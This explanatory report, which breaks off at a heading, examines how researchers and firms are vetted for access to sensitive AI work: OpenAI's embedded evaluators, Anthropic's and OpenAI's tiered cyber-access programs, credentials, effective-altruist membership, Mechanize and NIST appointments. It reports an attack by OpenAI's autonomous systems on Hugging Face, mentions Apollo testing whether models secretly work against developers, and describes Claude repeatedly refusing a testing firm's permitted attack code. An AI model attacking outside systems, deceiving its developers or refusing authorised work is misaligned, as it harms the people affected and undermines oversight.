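In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Later that month, *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued for this kind of access. It was published by Apollo Research, an organization that tests whether models deceive their developers. Outside evaluators had often seen only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo argued that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

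OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a program that admits staff from four organizations, each with its own task. The company named the first participants on November 16.

| Organization | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
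| METR | Bad behavior during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Six weeks from early December; no payment |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some for publication |

Working for one of these organizations does not guarantee access. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI's published protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

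OpenAI says that, depending on the task, the evaluators may see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and may talk to some staff (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Transluce can also read the models' raw reasoning. It may request more access during its work, which OpenAI can grant or refuse, and it will report publicly what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

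The rules on publication are tighter. OpenAI can ask evaluators to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to do so merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although its full report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that in September OpenAI had also asked assessors to give it time to fix problems before publishing.

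Critics said this fell well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and only to those OpenAI had approved in advance. None could read the company's internal chat, where an outsider might learn what worried the staff. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired, called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly retreat from. Transluce itself wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

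OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and can request official statements about things they learn informally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a proposal published in September by the AI governance research institute GovAI, had recommended continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The six-week pilot falls far short of that, though Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

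The dispute escalated within three weeks. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, had complained that OpenAI was treating the assignment as "one part of one model's training". According to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026), OpenAI called this a mischaracterization.

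OpenAI has legitimate reasons to limit what visitors see, since any of them could leak. But OpenAI also picks its own evaluators, approves their staff and decides what they may look at, so an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason not to annoy it. The main counterweight is that Apollo negotiated a right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the deal, and Meinke's complaint suggests that it has some force. Goodfire's position is harder to judge. Mowshowitz thought that its role looked like contract work for OpenAI and cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, an offer Goodfire reportedly turned down. Unlike Epoch's contributors, readers of Goodfire's findings can at least take that connection into account.

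### Researchers without an institution

An independent researcher has no team of six to send to San Francisco for four months, and few could work there unpaid for six weeks. Project Glasswing was also designed for organizations, although individual volunteers maintain much critical open-source software. Anthropic gave those maintainers a separate way to apply, and its Cyber Verification Program now takes applications from security professionals. Both routes require other evidence that applicants are trustworthy, because there is no employer to rely on.

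The downside of excluding independents depends on how much more often they leak. In the invented pool of 1,000 candidates, 20 of whom would leak, suppose 300 work for recognized institutions and 3 of those would leak, while 17 of the 700 independents would. An independent is then more than twice as likely to leak as an employee. Admitting only employees stops 17 leakers but turns away 683 sound candidates, or about 40 for each leaker stopped. The strict bar in the earlier example stopped 18 leakers and turned away 294 sound candidates. Affiliation may be a sign of reliability and still be a poor rule for admission, because nearly everyone in both groups is sound.

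Requiring an institutional affiliation also pushes researchers towards the large companies. Someone who needs to see sensitive work to study its dangers has to join one of the organizations that produce it and accept its confidentiality terms, which leaves the network with fewer members who are free to object. For example, Epoch's leaders knew about OpenAI's role in the FrontierMath benchmark for months but could not announce it, and the remaining details came out only after a contractor posted on a forum.

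A person can also lose an affiliation in a day for reasons unrelated to their trustworthiness. Before OpenAI fired Korbak, it had made him its technical contact for two outside groups investigating the Hugging Face attack. Afterwards he still knew what he had learned at the company, but a gatekeeper who judged people by their employer would have had no reason to show him anything new.

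## Track record and documented credentials

Researchers who lose a job can no longer rely on their employer's name, but they keep their publications, certificates and credit for their discoveries. A stranger can check much of this track record without anyone's help. However, nearly all of it is evidence of good research, and it contains little evidence of discretion because keeping a secret leaves no record.

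From outside, someone who has kept ten secrets for five years looks the same as someone who never had a secret to keep, or someone who leaked and wasn't caught. Suppose each of the 20 leakers in the invented pool of 1,000 candidates has a 30% chance of leaking in any given year. If people traced every leak, about 3 of the 20 would still have a clean record after five years. If they traced only one leak in ten, about 17 would, so the gatekeeper's five-year wait would have ruled out only about three leakers.

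### Secrets with an end date

Computer security has something closer to a record of discretion. In coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, keeps quiet while the maker prepares a fix, and publishes afterwards. Many of these flaws get a number in a public catalogue, CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), often with credit to the finder. Anyone can then see that the finder knew something valuable and reported it to the people who could fix it.

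OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the company's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for security work, to find two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. They confirmed the flaws and reported them to Google, which issued a fix under the number CVE-2026-15903. OpenAI also mentioned three critical flaws in "a popular database" and at least five in a mobile operating system, but named neither product because the repairs were still under way.

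A record of reporting security flaws privately is evidence of discretion and some evidence of motive, because the finder could have sold the flaws to attackers. But the finder only had to keep each flaw secret for a limited time and could expect public credit afterward, whereas a dangerous training method may have to stay secret indefinitely, with no credit. Someone who reported one flaw may also have sold another.

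The main sacrifice in reporting a flaw is giving up the chance to sell it, and that sacrifice is getting smaller. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6-Cyber found more than 400 flaws in the core of one popular operating system that could let an intruder gain extra privileges. Someone with that many flaws could report one for credit and sell the rest.

### Why defenders get more

AI companies look for this kind of evidence because they now give some defenders stronger tools than they give the public, a strategy known as differential access. They do this because a maintainer and an intruder might make the same request, such as "find vulnerabilities in my code", an example from OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Refusing both does more harm to the maintainer, because the intruder may be able to steal a strong model or use a freely downloadable one that is nearly as good.

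Advocates of differential access would open weak models to nearly everyone, require checks for access to stronger ones, and limit the most dangerous to a select few. Those few would include some defenders, who would otherwise face the first attacks made with such a model without having used one.

One proposal is to choose among applicants by how many people depend on an organization and how mature it is, meaning how well it protects its systems and whether it has the staff to use the tool. The maker of a major operating system scores high on both. A power company may be just as important but lack the expertise, so it might do better to get its protection through a security vendor. Independent researchers can find flaws in widely used software, but there are many of them and they are hard to oversee, so they would probably be among the first to lose access if models became much more dangerous.

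The number of people who depend on an organization measures need, as it did in Project Glasswing. Maturity mostly concerns protection against theft. The proposal checks intentions mainly by looking for a clean history, which, for the reasons above, is weak evidence. Its advocates also note that an AI company may be a poor judge of applicants who compete with it, and suggest that an independent body could accredit them instead.

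### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic blocks most security work on its generally available models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (October 6, 2026) replaced the single level of looser access for vetted professionals with three levels. The terms below come from the company's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
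|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that reported flaws are real | Authorized break-in tests, building attack tools | Authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations only | Organizations only |
| Evidence | Identity and a description of the work | Also proof of professional standing | Also authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks the Red Team tier doesn't allow |
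| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Individuals must have a passport or other government photo ID ready, and Anthropic may ask them for a live selfie. Organizations also give their legal name, address and registration number.

The proof of professional standing required for Red Team Access depends on the type of applicant. A security testing firm needs only one of four things: authority to issue CVE numbers, full membership in an international forum of incident response teams, a recent CVE credit, or an accreditation such as CREST. A company's in-house team must prove that the company runs a serious security program, name the team's leader, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also supply certificates,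 public work or a redacted test report.

Applicants for the two upper tiers must attest that they run background checks on staff and use company-controlled devices and phishing-resistant logins. Anthropic doesn't specify what the background checks should cover, and it relies on the applicant's word that they were done.

### One small firm's application

Marram Security, an invented firm, has six employees and is fourteen months old. Hospitals and banks pay it for penetration testing, which means breaking into their networks to show them the weak points. Claude keeps refusing to help with the attack code for these tests, so the owner applies for Red Team Access.

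Marram has no CVE credit and no accreditation, so it must meet all four of Anthropic's conditions for smaller firms. It needs a business registration at least a year old and public information about its services. At least two testers must hold certificates in offensive security, such as the OSCP. It also needs a client reference, or a redacted contract or test report, from the past twelve months.

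The owner links to the certificate issuer's directory, because a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Then the owner takes a report written for a hospital and blacks out everything that could identify the hospital. This may be the application's best test of discretion, since a firm that sends Anthropic a badly redacted report has shown that it is careless with its clients' secrets.

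If all goes well, Marram gets Defense Access within about two days and keeps it during the longer review. The approval that follows two weeks later doesn't cover work for its hospital clients. The standard terms allow a firm to work on its own systems and look for flaws independently, but paid work for clients needs a separate approval, which takes about another week. For that, the owner explains how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive, and names the company officer who signs off. Clients may see only finished work that Marram's staff have reviewed.

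Marram can then add colleagues from the team named in its application without reapplying. Only two team members need certificates, so a larger firm could meet the same condition with two certified testers on a team of 75.

Three months earlier, Marram would have failed on age, however good its staff were. But one recent CVE credit in the firm's name would have met the evidence requirement without any of the four conditions. A firm might earn that credit through Defense Access, the lower tier, because Anthropic lets members look for flaws independently and report them. The firm could then use the credit to qualify for the higher tier. A reviewer may notice this and refuse the firm, since meeting the requirements doesn't guarantee approval. But refused applicants can try again after seven days, which gives dishonest firms more attempts as well as helping honest ones that sent the wrong document.

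### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started its program in February 2026 with identity checks for individuals and an invitation-only route for people who needed more permissive models. It used track record mainly to award usage credits, setting aside $10 million and seeking teams with a proven record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

In April OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift from restricting what models can do towards checking who uses them. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) explained that the company wanted clear, objective criteria and automated checks instead of manual decisions, because it thought it neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend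 themselves".

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that the leading companies' models still often refused defenders' requests. That month OpenAI split the program, now called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved users general models with looser safeguards, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work. On OpenAI's own test of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% through Daybreak Red. The general model it was built on completed 2% for Blue users and 1.5% with ordinary safeguards.

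Access has narrowed as the models have grown stronger. In August OpenAI offered both tiers, Blue and Red, to approved individuals and organizations. By late November, according to OpenAI, individuals could apply only for Blue, although a few had Red as an exception. The newest model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires another approval in addition to Red. At the model's launch on November 5, Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that only a few approved customers would get it at first.

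The tighter controls are consistent with OpenAI's warning in April that specially trained models would need them. But OpenAI now also considers whether an applicant can strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, a judgment about usefulness that an automated identity check probably couldn't make. OpenAI describes its factors only in general terms, whereas Anthropic lists the documents it accepts. Vague criteria are harder to game, but they also make it harder for honest newcomers to know what they need to show.

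The checks on individuals are strict. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* lists a government ID check and "know your customer" screening, the kind of identity check banks perform. Individuals must also log in with a physical security key. OpenAI verifies the key's model electronically when the user registers it, so it doesn't have to rely on what the user reports.

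OpenAI won't explain the automated checks behind a failed verification, and its support staff can't override the result. A faulty automated check also repeats the same mistake for everyone it affects, whereas human reviewers' mistakes are scattered. At one point OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected. It apologized and invited those users to reapply, but didn't promise to readmit them.

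Both companies also watch what members do after admission. Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data, with some exceptions, and CyberScoop reported that OpenAI would closely monitor organizations in Daybreak Red. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it doesn't expect its identity and use-case questions to prevent all misuse, and that they work alongside its other safeguards. An alignment researcher who emails a draft has no such safeguards after sending it.

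OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum* adds a financial stake. An organization warrants that its answers are true and must report any suspected misuse. It must also cover third parties' losses if someone misuses its credentials, without the usual cap on liability, unless it is a government body that can't legally agree to this. A large company would take that liability seriously, but it wouldn't deter a shell company with no money.

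### How much each item proves

Vetting must establish four things: good intentions, discretion, judgment about what is dangerous, and resistance to pressure and theft. Neither company designed its program to find people who can keep research secret, so the evidence is more relevant to some of these than to others.

| Evidence | What it bears on | How hard it is to fake or buy |
|---|---|---|
| Government ID and selfie | None of the four directly, but somebody can be held responsible | Hard to forge well; an accomplice with a clean name can apply instead |
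| Offensive security certificate | Technical skill, and perhaps judgment | Hard to fake if the reviewer checks the issuer's directory; a firm can hire a holder |
| Recent CVE credit | Discretion for weeks or months, and to some extent intentions | Hard to fake, but getting easier to earn with AI |
| Accreditation of a testing firm | Depends on what the accreditor examined; often protection against theft | Slow to earn; a buyer could take over an accredited firm |
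| Client reference or redacted report | Discretion | Easy to stage with a friendly client |
| Year-old business registration | Very little except patience | Cheap |
| Background checks on staff | Intentions, and sometimes exposure to pressure, such as heavy debts | Easy to claim if the applicant only attests to them |
| Physical security key | Resistance to theft | Cheap to buy, hard to fake when the company verifies the device |

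Certificates are the clearest example of a credential that is hard to fake but is weak evidence of trustworthiness. A tester who passes a difficult exam in breaking into networks has proved a skill that a criminal would also want. The exam helps screen out people who would misunderstand a shared tool, and it gives the holder a career to lose, but it doesn't show which of two equally skilled people would sell what they find.

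The four pieces of evidence are also less independent than they look, because a single plan could produce them all. A criminal group that wanted approval as a small testing firm could register a company, put up a website, hire two certified testers, arrange a friendly client and then wait a year. That effort would deter casual applicants, but some patient attackers have spent more than a year gaining trust that they intended to betray.

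### Could alignment research have an equivalent?

Alignment researchers have no directory they can link to as evidence of their track record. No one certifies that a researcher is discreet, and no public catalogue records who reported a dangerous finding quietly. Gatekeepers can't rely on authorization either. A hospital can permit a security test of its own network, and a gatekeeper can check that permission, but a faster way to train models has no owner whose permission would make it safe to share.

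In AI research, the closest match to reporting a software flaw is reporting a flaw in a model. A researcher who finds a way around a model's safeguards can tell the developer, wait for a repair and then publish, which leaves much the same record. That record would be reasonable evidence for a network deciding whom to trust with similar findings. It would be weaker evidence about someone who wants to read about training methods, because no repair makes those methods harmless.

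Former employers could supply better evidence. An organization that lists who knows each secret, as Conjecture did, could tell another network in confidence that a former employee had held four secrets for three years with no known leak. Unlike a publication list, this reference would describe the person's record of keeping secrets. However, it would miss any undiscovered leaks, and the employer would have to reveal that the four secrets existed.

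A network could also build a record itself by giving newcomers minor secrets before serious ones. If each newcomer's copy had slightly different wording, a leaked passage would show whose copy it came from. This directly tests whether newcomers keep secrets, but it misses anyone who repeats the idea in their own words. An opportunist would also keep the minor secrets to get access to the serious ones.

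Researchers can use cryptography to show afterwards that they kept some secrets. A researcher can run a document through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint, and post only the fingerprint. Nobody can reconstruct the document from the fingerprint, especially if the researcher adds random characters before computing it. If the researcher releases the document three years later, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the researcher had that exact text when they posted it. A few such releases would show that a person can keep an interesting result unpublished.

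The method can't show that the researcher told no one privately, and it works only for findings that eventually become safe to release. If a secret must never come out, a gatekeeper can learn how someone handled it only by asking the people who shared it.

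## Membership in the effective-altruist and rationalist communities

In AI safety, the people who could say how a candidate handled a secret often know one another through the effective-altruist or rationalist community. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good, and its donors have funded much AI safety work. The rationalist community formed around the online forum LessWrong and tries to improve how people think. A researcher in either community may send a sensitive draft to a stranger mainly because the stranger seems to belong too.

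Neither community keeps a list of members. EA's nearest equivalent is a pledge to give at least 10% of one's income to effective charities, but many active members have never signed it. Two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, started the pledge in 2009 (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). People therefore infer membership from whether somebody goes to the movement's conferences, writes on LessWrong or the EA Forum, has friends in the community, works in one of its shared offices, or holds a grant from Open Philanthropy, for years the movement's largest funder. Insiders sometimes name a set of opinions after the office where people hold them, such as Constellation in Berkeley or Trajan House in Oxford.

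Attendance at a training program is another sign. MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, and about 2,200 people entered its selection process for summer 2026. Admission shows that somebody thought well of the fellow's research. Fellows also tend to get an office desk and new friends, and some get a second fellowship. Of more than 600 alumni of nine such programs, 21.5% had done at least one other. A gatekeeper who counts the fellowship, the desk and the friends as three signs may be counting one admission decision three times.

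*Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well* (2025) describes the rationalists as more focused on accurate beliefs and good decisions than on doing good. For a gatekeeper, membership in the rationalist community is therefore weaker evidence of good intentions than membership in the effective-altruist community, though it may be better evidence that someone has thought about infohazards.

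### How many safety researchers belong?

Much early AI safety work developed in these communities because few universities or companies wanted it. People could discuss the dangers of very capable AI on LessWrong when the subject could embarrass an academic, and EA donors were looking for large problems that others neglected. Later, as Forlini describes, many EAs took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They thought AI could do enormous good but might destroy humanity unless somebody found a way to keep it obedient to people.

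Good figures for how many safety researchers identify with either community are hard to find, and the closest surveys have a sampling problem. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers but recruited nearly all of them through a post on LessWrong. Justen, Base and Li sent a questionnaire to 54 AI safety experts in 2023 and got 19 replies. They warned that the answers reflected the views of experts well known to staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which could differ from those of the whole field.

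People are also dropping the effective-altruist label. Mjreard's *The Soul of EA is in Trouble* (2025) describes a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. They can truthfully deny being effective altruists while still having EA friends, grants and opinions.

The field has been taking in people from outside these communities. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts 489 full-time-equivalent staff at 45 organizations doing non-technical safety work. More than 300 researchers on Google Scholar now list AI governance as a field, up from 45 in 2022, and many of them may never have been to an EA conference.

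### The argument from shared values

Few people write down the case for treating membership as a credential, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Members think that faster AI progress is dangerous.
2. People who think so keep dangerous findings private.
3. The belief is hard to fake.

If all this is true, a gatekeeper can trust members more than other people who seem equally able. Membership would also be a more lasting safeguard than an employer's threat of dismissal, because someone who fears what the information could do has the same reason to keep quiet wherever they work.

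Many EA members may care more about poverty or animals than about AI, which would weaken the claim about what members believe. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a companion report to the alignment survey, covers about 250 people who were active in EA. Roughly 30% thought the movement's shift towards the long-term future was positive, and 35% disagreed. In the discussion under the report, a researcher on EA's much larger regular survey replied that the most engaged members do put AI first. Among more than 500 people working for EA organizations, AI risk and biosecurity were the top priorities. One survey measured how promising people thought a cause was, and the other measured how much money and effort they thought it should get, so both results may be right. Gatekeepers mostly meet people who work on AI, and the larger survey is the better guide to what those people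 believe.

A more serious objection is that a person can think AI is dangerous and still want some of it to arrive sooner, so a gatekeeper can't tell from someone's concern about AI whether they would want a particular training method to spread. Many of Anthropic's supporters, for example, hold that a careful company should stay at the front of the race. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of leaders in the field estimated the chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses power before 2100. The median was 25%, and nobody said less than 5%. The organizers had invited people partly for their interest in the problem, so the high figures aren't surprising, but even this group disagreed about whether to put more or less effort into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI.

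Many people outside these communities also worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Forlini cites a 2026 Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78% of 111 AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Agreeing with a survey statement shows much less commitment than building a career around the problem, but a gatekeeper who admits only community members will still turn away many people who share the concern.

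The alignment survey gives some reason to doubt that worried people keep dangerous findings private. About two-thirds of the researchers favored pausing or slowing AI development, yet they generally disagreed that alignment research shouldn't be done if it has some probability of advancing capabilities. They also wrongly expected their colleagues to see safety and capabilities work as incompatible. A network member may therefore trust other members to be stricter about this risk than they are.

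The best reply is that the survey asked only about doing such research, which a careful person can do without telling anyone. However, Berg and colleagues suspect that alignment researchers don't mind the overlap because the rest of the field is moving so fast that their own work adds little to its progress. Researchers who think this have little reason to keep their results secret.

Members may also keep a finding from the public but share it with their employer. Joe Carlsmith led research at a funder on how soon powerful AI might come and how bad it might be. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he explains his decision to join Anthropic and help design Claude's character. Moves like this are common, and many people make them to reduce the danger. But anyone who has shared a faster training method with a colleague at a funder may feel differently about having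 done so once the colleague works for a company that trains models.

The argument that membership is hard to fake relies on what economists call a costly signal, a sign of trustworthiness that is much harder for an untrustworthy person to produce than for a trustworthy one. Writing about AI risk in 2010 was such a signal, since it brought little money and some ridicule. Writing about it in 2026 can lead to a fellowship, a grant or a well-paid job, and the communities have published nearly everything a newcomer would need to sound like a member. Language models can also draft the forum posts. Even early and expensive commitment was not always sincere, as the movement learned from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and one of the movement's largest donors.

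A gatekeeper can still look for sacrifices that an impostor would be unlikely to make, such as donating for ten years or turning down a well-paid job. It may also help to describe an unfamiliar case and ask the candidate what they would publish, because memorized phrases will be of little use. This is a good test of whether someone understands the arguments for caution, but a person can understand those arguments and still disagree with them.

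### Mechanize

In April 2025, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left Epoch AI to start a company called Mechanize. It planned to build simulated workplaces, tests and training data to teach AI systems to do people's jobs, and its stated goal was "the full automation of the economy". Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch in 2022 (Dyos, 2025, *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, Fortune).

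Epoch had most of the usual marks of membership. Open Philanthropy had funded it, it had asked for donations on the EA Forum in early 2023, and it was still advertising jobs there in December 2024. As a precaution, staff told colleagues what they planned to publish so that anyone could object, according to the discussion under *Announcing Epoch*. A commenter there was already worried that Epoch's work might get people excited about building bigger models.

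The reaction on the EA Forum was mostly unhappy. Jeroen W, in *Jeroen W's Shortform*, feared "another situation like Anthropic", in which people with EA connections start a company that makes AI more capable. Jeroen W asked the founders to explain in writing why they thought the project was beneficial and low-risk, and suggested an open debate on the forum. Others complained that Epoch had publicly wished the three well. One commenter asked whether an organization whose views had changed should return its unspent money, since donors might not have given so much for so long had they known.

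The founders answered that automating labor could bring vast abundance, higher living standards, and goods nobody can yet imagine. Barnett called the company a bet that most of AI's value would come from broad automation rather than from "geniuses in a data center". Besiroglu told TechCrunch that wages would rise because people would be more valuable in the roles AI couldn't fill. He added that even if wages fell, people also have income from rents, dividends and government payments. These answers about jobs and growth do little to address the critics' main worry of catastrophe.

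The three founders disagreed with their critics about the risk of an AI catastrophe. Several commenters pointed out that all three had long doubted the standard arguments for AI risk, and that Barnett in particular had been very open about it. Jaime Sevilla, who stayed on as Epoch's director, wrote that he too had grown more skeptical as he learned more, although his staff held a range of views. He supported faster AI development on balance, so that people alive now would benefit sooner. He wouldn't accept a 100-year delay even if it cut the chance of AI being bad for the world from 15% to 1%.

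So the claim that members think faster progress is dangerous was false of at least four people at an organization that many members had considered part of their community. Some commenters said that the founders were never really members, and they may be right. But that doesn't help a gatekeeper, who would have had to decide in 2024 from evidence such as the grant, the forum posts and the colleagues. None of that evidence was faked. The gatekeeper would have learned more from reading what Barnett had written than from knowing who paid his salary.

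Mechanize is weaker evidence about whether worried people keep secrets, because its founders weren't very worried and nobody showed that they had leaked any. But Besiroglu had helped manage an organization that kept OpenAI's part in FrontierMath confidential for months because a contract required it, so people can evidently be discreet without believing that AI is likely to end in disaster. The three founders also knew a great deal about measuring AI progress, and they could use that knowledge to speed that progress up without revealing a secret.

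The value of membership as a sign of reliability depends on what members really believe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of members and 60% of other candidates think faster progress is dangerous. Suppose also that 90% of people who think so would keep a dangerous finding private, compared with 50% of those who don't. Then 86% of members would keep it private, compared with 74% of other candidates. If only 70% of apparent members hold the belief, the figure for them falls to 78%, four percentage points above that for other candidates. Asking candidates whether they think faster progress is dangerous, if they answered honestly, would separate a group that is 90% reliable from one that is 50% reliable.

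### What newcomers to biosecurity couldn't learn

Even a sincere believer has to know which findings are dangerous, and a community can be bad at teaching this. According to a critique on the EA Forum, this was a problem among EAs working on biosecurity, the prevention of pandemics and biological attacks. Senior people there disagreed about what counted as an infohazard, and they couldn't easily explain their reasons to juniors without spreading the hazard. Open Philanthropy's staff controlled access to all of EA's efforts to bring people into the field. They were more cautious than many experts and had very little time, so newcomers had little chance to learn how they made these judgments by talking to them.

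As a predictable result, juniors deferred to seniors without following the reasoning, and many fixed on a few projects that everyone seemed to regard as safe to discuss. One researcher was tired of newcomers asking whether the work would be on protective equipment or ultraviolet light. According to the critique, high-end respirators for 1% of the world's population, 80 million people, would cost $40 billion at $500 each and keep for only about five years. Whether they are worth buying depends on what kind of pathogen someone might release, which people avoided discussing.

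Outsiders saw people recommending policies without giving their full reasons. A professor who sympathized with EA didn't understand how its biosecurity people expected to solve a problem they couldn't discuss. A mentor of the critique's author said this was already causing a backlash.

The critique suggested a manual with clearer guidance, a hotline and a gated online forum. The hotline would be a trusted person whom newcomers could text at any time to ask whether something was an infohazard and where, if anywhere, to discuss it. This would have helped the newcomer in the discussion of porby's proposal who didn't know whom to invite to read a research log. Users would still have to reveal the idea to the person answering, so the choice of that person would matter a great deal. The forum would let more people debate the hard cases and learn from them, but somebody would have to decide whom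 to admit, and the critique gave no criteria for doing so.

A grantmaker at another EA funder replied that infohazards explained only part of the silence. Writing things up also takes time, funders worry about their relations with future donors, and organizations worry about their public image. The grantmaker thought these other obstacles were easier to remove, and that the field could openly discuss plenty of harmless subjects, such as how to maintain the norm against biological weapons. If so, some of the silence was ordinary institutional caution, and gatekeepers shouldn't treat it as evidence of discretion.

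Nonlinear's digest of writing on infohazards mentions a survey in which a few EAs similarly complained that certain groups were far more cautious than experts in their field thought necessary. The digest also warns that a secret network for discussing risks will exclude some people, which can sour relations between members and outsiders.

Selecting people by community membership would determine who is left out. In the alignment survey, men outnumbered women by about nine to one, about 55% of respondents were politically progressive, and only four people called themselves conservative. None of these traits has an obvious connection with keeping secrets. In the 2023 expert survey, a majority thought that engaging with EA generally improved people's safety work, for example by encouraging careful reasoning and sensible priorities. But Justen and colleagues also found strong support, especially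 among governance specialists, for bringing in many more people who weren't engaged with EA.

### When membership counts against a candidate

Outside the communities, people may read the same signs as evidence of bias. In March 2024 the US government was preparing to appoint Paul Christiano to its new AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST. Christiano had helped invent the standard method of training models on human feedback, and had well-known ties to EA. VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that staff and scientists were threatening to resign because they feared his association with EA and with longtermism, the view that the long-term future should take priority, would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source said the agency had rushed the hiring through without telling people, reportedly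 on direct orders from the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo.

The evidence for the revolt is thin. VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources with direct knowledge, named no employee who objected, and didn't say how many had threatened to leave. A commenter on the EA Forum doubted that the sources worked at NIST at all. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists said on the record that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for tasks the president had given the institute, such as assessing whether AI could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Kaushik also understood why scientists used to careful measurement were uneasy about testing for hypothetical risks. Raimondo made the appointment anyway, and the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* lists Christiano as Head of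 AI Safety.

If the report is right, the objectors didn't accuse Christiano of being likely to leak anything, but worried that he would find catastrophic risk wherever he looked because he already believed in it. An AI safety network might admit him partly for that belief. Both reactions treat membership in these communities as a summary of a person's opinions, which was unnecessary here because Christiano had published his at length.

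The institute, since renamed CAISI, had another dispute over an appointment in April 2026, when its new head, Collin Burns, left in less than a week. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, relayed a Washington Post report that the Trump administration had pushed Burns out because he used to work at Anthropic, a company it was in conflict with. The reported objection to Burns did not involve EA. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*.

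By September 2026 senior officials were attacking effective altruism by name. The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, called the movement's ideology dangerous. Forlini reports that opponents of regulation were using such attacks to discredit wider concern about AI before it could lead to legislation.

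This gives researchers who want government work a new reason to hide their connections. Well before the Pentagon took an interest, most of the experts in the 2023 survey thought that EA-branded organizations working on AI safety should drop the brand. If the researchers with the most to lose stop writing on the forums and going to the conferences, a gatekeeper who relies on those signs will start to miss committed members but may still easily find people who joined for the jobs.

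## Government security clearance

Researchers who take government work may face a more thorough check than any AI company or community conducts. A security clearance is a government's decision, after an investigation, that a person may receive classified information. People outside government might reasonably treat a clearance as the best available evidence that a stranger can keep a secret. The US system is very large and well documented, and studies of American spies show what kinds of people pass its checks.

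### From job offer to continuous vetting

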